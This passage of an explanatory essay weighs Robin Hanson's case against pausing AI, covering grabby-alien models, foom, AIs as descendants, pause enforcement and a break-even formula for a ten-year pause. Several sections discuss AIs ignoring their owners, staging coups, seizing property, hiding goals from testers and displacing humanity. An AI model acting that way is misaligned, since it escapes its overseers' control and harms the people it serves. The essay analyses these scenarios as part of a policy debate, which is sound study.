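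However, rivals could exist without hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models expansions that can begin in any galaxy, with new ones starting at a constant rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If civilizations expand at a tenth of light speed, one start per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today, and near light speed, one per billion is enough. The result doesn't show whether any expanding civilizations exist.

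Other critics question treating humanity's date as a random draw. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, points out that if grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them, so our not belonging to one is odd. Hanson and colleagues compare humanity only with civilizations at their origin, which excludes those later observers. Barta answers that the same reasoning would let us exclude observers around red dwarfs, which are small, long-lived stars, and then humanity wouldn't be early. The objection is weaker if grabby civilizations consist mostly of machines that aren't conscious.

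A replication of the model found a related problem. The estimate of Earth's hard steps compares Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, and humanity is not especially early among those. Humanity looks early only when compared with civilizations on all planets, and in that comparison its date is itself evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are uninhabitable. Either would explain the date without aliens. Using a range of values for every parameter, the replication found about an 85% chance that humanity will never encounter a grabby civilization. That figure is sensitive to assumptions about red dwarfs, and someone certain that planets orbiting them can support advanced life should still expect grabby aliens.

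It also depends on which rule of reasoning is used, and there is no agreed way to choose. Under the self-indication assumption, which favors theories where more observers like us exist, grabby aliens were almost certain in the same replication. Kipping applies that assumption to the simpler model and finds that it most favors a universe about 63% full, not far from the 40 to 50% that Hanson and colleagues estimate.

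Someone unsure whether rivals exist should weight the two estimates of the loss from delay by how much is at stake in each case, as well as by probability, because there is much more to lose without rivals. At half of light speed, a civilization alone in the universe could reach 8.25 billion light-years. With rivals a billion light-years away, it could reach only half a billion, which gives it about 1/4,500 of the volume. If value adds up across space, even a 1% chance of being alone accounts for most of the expected value of humanity's expansion. A ten-year delay then loses about 2 parts in a billion of that value, almost the same as if rivals were impossible. The higher estimates for a universe with rivals matter mainly to someone who is nearly certain that rivals exist, or who cares about humanity's share of the space it could get.

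*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding aliens would be easy to see. An infrared survey found no obvious galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, but it could have missed machines that used less energy. If aliens that are hard to see claim territory and exclude newcomers as grabby ones do, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they expand. The loss from delay stays about the same, because the time until contact in the model doesn't depend on speed.

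Grabby aliens might instead already control our region and allow new civilizations to develop inside it, perhaps to study them. Humanity would then have no unclaimed space nearby to lose by waiting, and how far it could expand would depend on what the aliens permit. But aliens who allow this would set no deadline for new civilizations to appear, so they would not explain why humanity is early.

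## 2022 to 2026: Hanson's case against pausing AI

A pause of a few decades would lose so few galaxies that its worth depends on how much danger it removes and whether it ever ends. Hanson has written about both questions since 2022, mostly on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, and thinks a pause would remove little danger and might never end.

### AI as one more technology

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022) assumes that AI will spread as technologies such as energy and transport do, with many competing firms selling systems of similar ability that improve gradually and take over one task after another. AIs would then help and harm people mainly through the roles they fill, such as supplier or employer, and competition would limit the harm as it does now. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that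 ran a company or an army could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but human managers and generals already stage coups, and Hanson sees no reason to fear an AI's coup more. Where a loss of control would hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he relies on liability insurance.

If this is right, early work on controlling AI is a poor use of resources. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compares this work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help, and resources saved now can fund better-informed work later.

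*AI Risk, Again* (March 2023) forecasts that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, probably to an economy dominated by AI, and then double every few months or faster. Hanson measures today's control problems by how much leaders of organizations extract at the expense of owners, customers and suppliers. He thinks humans would have a rich and growing future even if AIs extracted two or four times as much, as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

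The following month Hanson wrote an essay for the magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), against a proposed six-month moratorium. He takes the risk of sudden job loss seriously. Most people own neither AIs nor the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need, so they could starve without enough charity if AI quickly took most jobs. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if this happened. He also considers a revolt in which AIs seize human property. Fear of punishment, and of becoming the next target, deters most human groups from seizing others' property, and he expects it to deter AIs too. This deterrence works only if no AI, or alliance of AIs, is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

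### Foom

Foom is the scenario in which one AI system becomes extremely powerful by improving itself very fast. Hanson has argued about it for well over a decade with Yudkowsky, who once shared a blog with him. Hanson says foom requires a small venture to find one enormously powerful innovation and keep it from all its rivals. The resulting system must excel at almost everything, manage its own vast internal coordination problems and act on goals of its own. Those goals must end up far from what its owners want, and the owners must fail to notice despite heavy testing. In his Quillette essay, Hanson puts the chance of all this happening at much less than 1%. The largest innovations in history led to the first humans, farming and industry, and he notes that in each case a large part of the relevant world grew rapidly together.

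A list of conditions yields a tiny probability only if they are fairly independent and each is fairly unlikely. Six independent conditions will all hold 0.4% of the time if each has a 40% chance, but 26% of the time if each has an 80% chance. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. For example, an AI could have the wrong goals before its rise begins, so its goals would not have to change during the rise. On internal coordination, a reply on the forum LessWrong, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, points out that training adjusts every part of a neural network toward a single objective. A chief executive cannot adjust a workforce in this way.

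More importantly, humans could lose control without foom. If many AIs run companies and armies, competition between them protects humans only while some of the AIs remain on the humans' side. AIs trained in similar ways could share the same flaws. Hanson accepts that AIs may gradually become so wealthy that humans no longer run civilization. He objects that many critics would reject this outcome even if the AIs had earned their position under the rules that now apply to people.

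Hanson's timelines have held up less well than his doubts about foom. In the 2019 interview, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2023, Hanson called it an odd time to worry because chatbots were so unlike "self-improving very-broadly-able full-agents with hidden intentions". Developers have since turned such models into agents that write software.

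Even if advanced AI arrives early, it may arrive gradually. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects the tasks that only humans can do to hold back growth for some time, as the weakest link limits a chain, which is close to the gradual change Hanson expects. But a shorter schedule undermines Hanson's case for waiting, because he advised people to postpone work on controlling AI until they had concrete systems to study, and they now have them. When a reader of one of his posts suggested in mid-2026 that he had changed his mind about the dates, Hanson replied that he had not discussed timescales in the post.

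### AIs as descendants

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In Hanson's summary, they argue that training a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances, so nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful. They also argue that most of the things these AIs might want would lead them to kill us.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied on the day of publication that this argument proves too much. Selection and culture will also change human descendants, nobody can predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful than people alive today. By the same reasoning, we would have to prevent them from existing. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he had already argued that cultures change at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. If that pace rises more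 than fiftyfold in the next century or so, people could live to see human descendants with values very foreign to their own.

By mid-2026 Hanson was calling AIs our descendants outright. He argues that people make them by distilling the behavior and ideals in human texts, so they inherit human culture, including some respect for ancestors. He grants that they might kill their ancestors but says this is "hardly something to expect". When a reader objected that evolution is full of such cases, Hanson replied that expecting an event means giving it a chance above 50%. Under the break-even rule, a much lower risk would justify a temporary pause.

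The descendants argument also depends on how much AIs inherit. Human children get nearly the same genes as their parents, and so feel similar kinds of hunger, fear and attachment. An AI inherits only culture, and it can learn to predict what people write without caring about what they care about. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider culture minor compared with DNA, whereas he thinks culture makes humans very pliable. Calling AIs descendants doesn't settle this disagreement. Even someone who accepts the word might want a pause because, as another of Hanson's readers observed, parents don't let children drive until they are mature enough.

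Hanson also thinks an AI's training probably gives some evidence of what it will later want. In a discussion of his 2025 reply, Falk Lieder argued that evolution's "mistakes" were often predictable. For example, an animal that evolved to detect sugar will probably also like a sweetener that triggers the same detector. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. If Lieder is even partly right, the claim that doom is nearly certain is hard to defend. But researchers could then also predict some failures, which would be useful work to do during a pause.

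### What happened when people blocked change

In a mid-2026 post, Hanson argues from history that opponents have often blocked big changes in some region for a time, and that on average those regions did badly. His standard example is nuclear power, which he says has been kept from most of its potential for seventy years by regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios. In 2023 he feared that voters who could see the future clearly would block AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress stopped.

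Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes Hanson with approval and lists failed predictions of doom, such as Bertrand Russell's in 1963 that humanity would probably not survive the century. Any such list is biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The record also omits disasters that people avoided by blocking a change that really was dangerous. Warnings about smaller harms have a more mixed record. algon33, in *The doomers were right*, argues that television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, as critics had warned.

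Another objection, from one of Hanson's readers, is that his evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, whereas in a worldwide pause nobody would go ahead. A region that refuses a technology suffers partly because its neighbors overtake it in trade and war, and a global pause would spare everyone that loss. But neighbors also help to end a block, by showing the region what it is missing or by forcing it to change. Hanson says that outside forces ended past blocks, and a global pause would have none. A global pause may therefore do less harm each year than the regional record suggests, but last longer.

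Hanson adds that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a big change until it looked good and then let it through. There are small precedents, such as the halt that leading biologists called in 1974 to some experiments with recombinant DNA. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules the following year, but the halt was voluntary and narrow, and the biologists wanted to resume their own work. Nuclear power is also a poor example for Hanson's case. When readers pointed to the reactors now running, he replied that the potential had been vastly larger, which describes a slowdown rather than a permanent block.

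### What a pause would teach, and who would enforce it

Hanson thinks people would learn little during a pause, because most of what they know about AI comes from using it. He is partly right, since nobody would have found every problem with chatbots by theory alone. A reader in the discussion of Hanson's 2025 reply quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who mentions chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave a spouse, and says that companies rush to fix such behavior. But people can learn this way only from failures that leave them able to correct the problem.

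A pause in building more capable systems would also leave the existing ones in use. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a version in which one company stops training more powerful models and moves its staff to products and to alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend. The company resumes training if others do not follow. Researchers during such a pause would have far more to study than Hanson's imaginary planners in the year 1000.

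Hanson calls the powers that a global pause would need "scary huge". At a November 2026 panel, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Ord thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. These would mostly burden the owners of large data centers. They would work less well if progress in chips and algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, so a pause might need more intrusive enforcement the longer it lasted.

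Irving's version needs no world authority, but without one it cannot stop a determined rival. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast to go. That might make the decision more legitimate, but the assembly would still need someone to enforce its decision, and Hanson expects committees of this sort never to give approval.

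### If the pause never ends

Hanson worried about permanent halts before he wrote about AI pauses. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable before it settles space. Ord suggests centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that only a world government could prevent every practically irreversible change for that long. He argues that people would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and that it might continue forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* (May 2023), he asks readers to picture a similar future, in which people somehow permanently prevent any AI that might take control.

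A pause might also become permanent for lack of money. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that investors' momentum drives most current progress and would be hard to restart. Matthew Barnett, another critic of pauses, also worries that a pause could become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom favors short pauses at the stage when extra time would improve safety most, but warns that a broader pause could become entrenched. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that a lasting halt is unlikely.

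Grace's view seems more plausible on a cosmic timescale. AI is so valuable that a pause would be hard to start, and people would be tempted to end it every year it lasted. On that timescale, a halt would count as permanent only if it lasted far longer than the seventy years for which Hanson says regulators have held back nuclear power. The larger danger is that a war or pandemic destroys civilization during a long halt, or that a government built to enforce the halt becomes impossible to remove.

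Hanson has made most of the claims needed for an argument linking AI pauses to lost galaxies. In a 2021 post, which Arjun Panickssery reproduces in the collection *Our Future*, he says that most of the effects our descendants can expect to have on the universe come if they turn grabby. Elsewhere he predicts a conflict between people who would let colonists leave and people who would keep everyone home to preserve central control. In a 2022 post in the same collection, he worries about control among grabby civilizations too, saying that those that fear future wars at their borders tax their interiors so heavily that they may waste most of their resources. But neither his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares nor his mid-2026 post against a pause mentions lost galaxies. He comes closest in *AI Risk, Again*, where he doubts that slower progress would merely spread the same total progress over a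 longer time.

### The break-even rule with takeover and permanence

The earlier rule can take in these disputes. The extension that follows is this reference's own, not Hanson's. Set the value of a future in which humanity or its chosen successors expand into space at 1, and let

- Δ*p* be the cut that a pause makes in the chance that AIs displace us and take the space,
- *u* be the value of a future run by those AIs,
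- *v* be the value of the same space in alien hands, or 0 if nobody else would use it,
- *q* be the chance that the pause becomes permanent,
- *L* be the share of volume lost to the delay.

Preventing a takeover gains 1 − *u*. A permanent pause loses 1 − *v*, as extinction does, and a temporary one loses only the share *L* of that. To first order, a pause is worthwhile if

Δ*p*(1 − *u*) > (1 − *v*)(*q* + *L*).

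The approximation assumes that a takeover after the pause is unlikely. If a takeover remains likely, a permanent halt loses less, and the rule is somewhat biased against pauses. Any extra chance of extinction from other causes during the pause should be included in *q*, since it has the same effect on who gets the space.

The table shows two invented sets of values for a ten-year pause. Hanson has not given figures for most of these quantities, but the second set follows the direction of his views. Both sets use the value of *L* from the case where rivals are a billion light-years away.

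| | Worried about takeover | Closer to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*p* | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| *u* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *v* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *q* | 1% | 5% |
| *L* | 15 parts per billion | 15 parts per billion |
| Gain from the pause | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Loss from the pause | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| *q* at which they are equal | 9% | 0.1% |

Pausing comes out ahead by a factor of nine in one column and behind by a factor of fifty in the other. Removing *L* would not change any figure below it. The pause would have to last almost seven million years for *L* to matter as much as a 1% chance that the pause is permanent.

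The descendants argument affects the value of *u*. If AIs that displaced us would be worth no more than aliens, then *u* equals *v*, and a pause is worthwhile whenever it cuts the chance of takeover by more than *q* + *L*. If they would carry on much of human culture, as Hanson expects, *u* is higher, and a pause has to cut the chance of takeover by more to justify the same risk of a permanent halt. With the values in his column, Δ*p* would have to be at least five times *q*.
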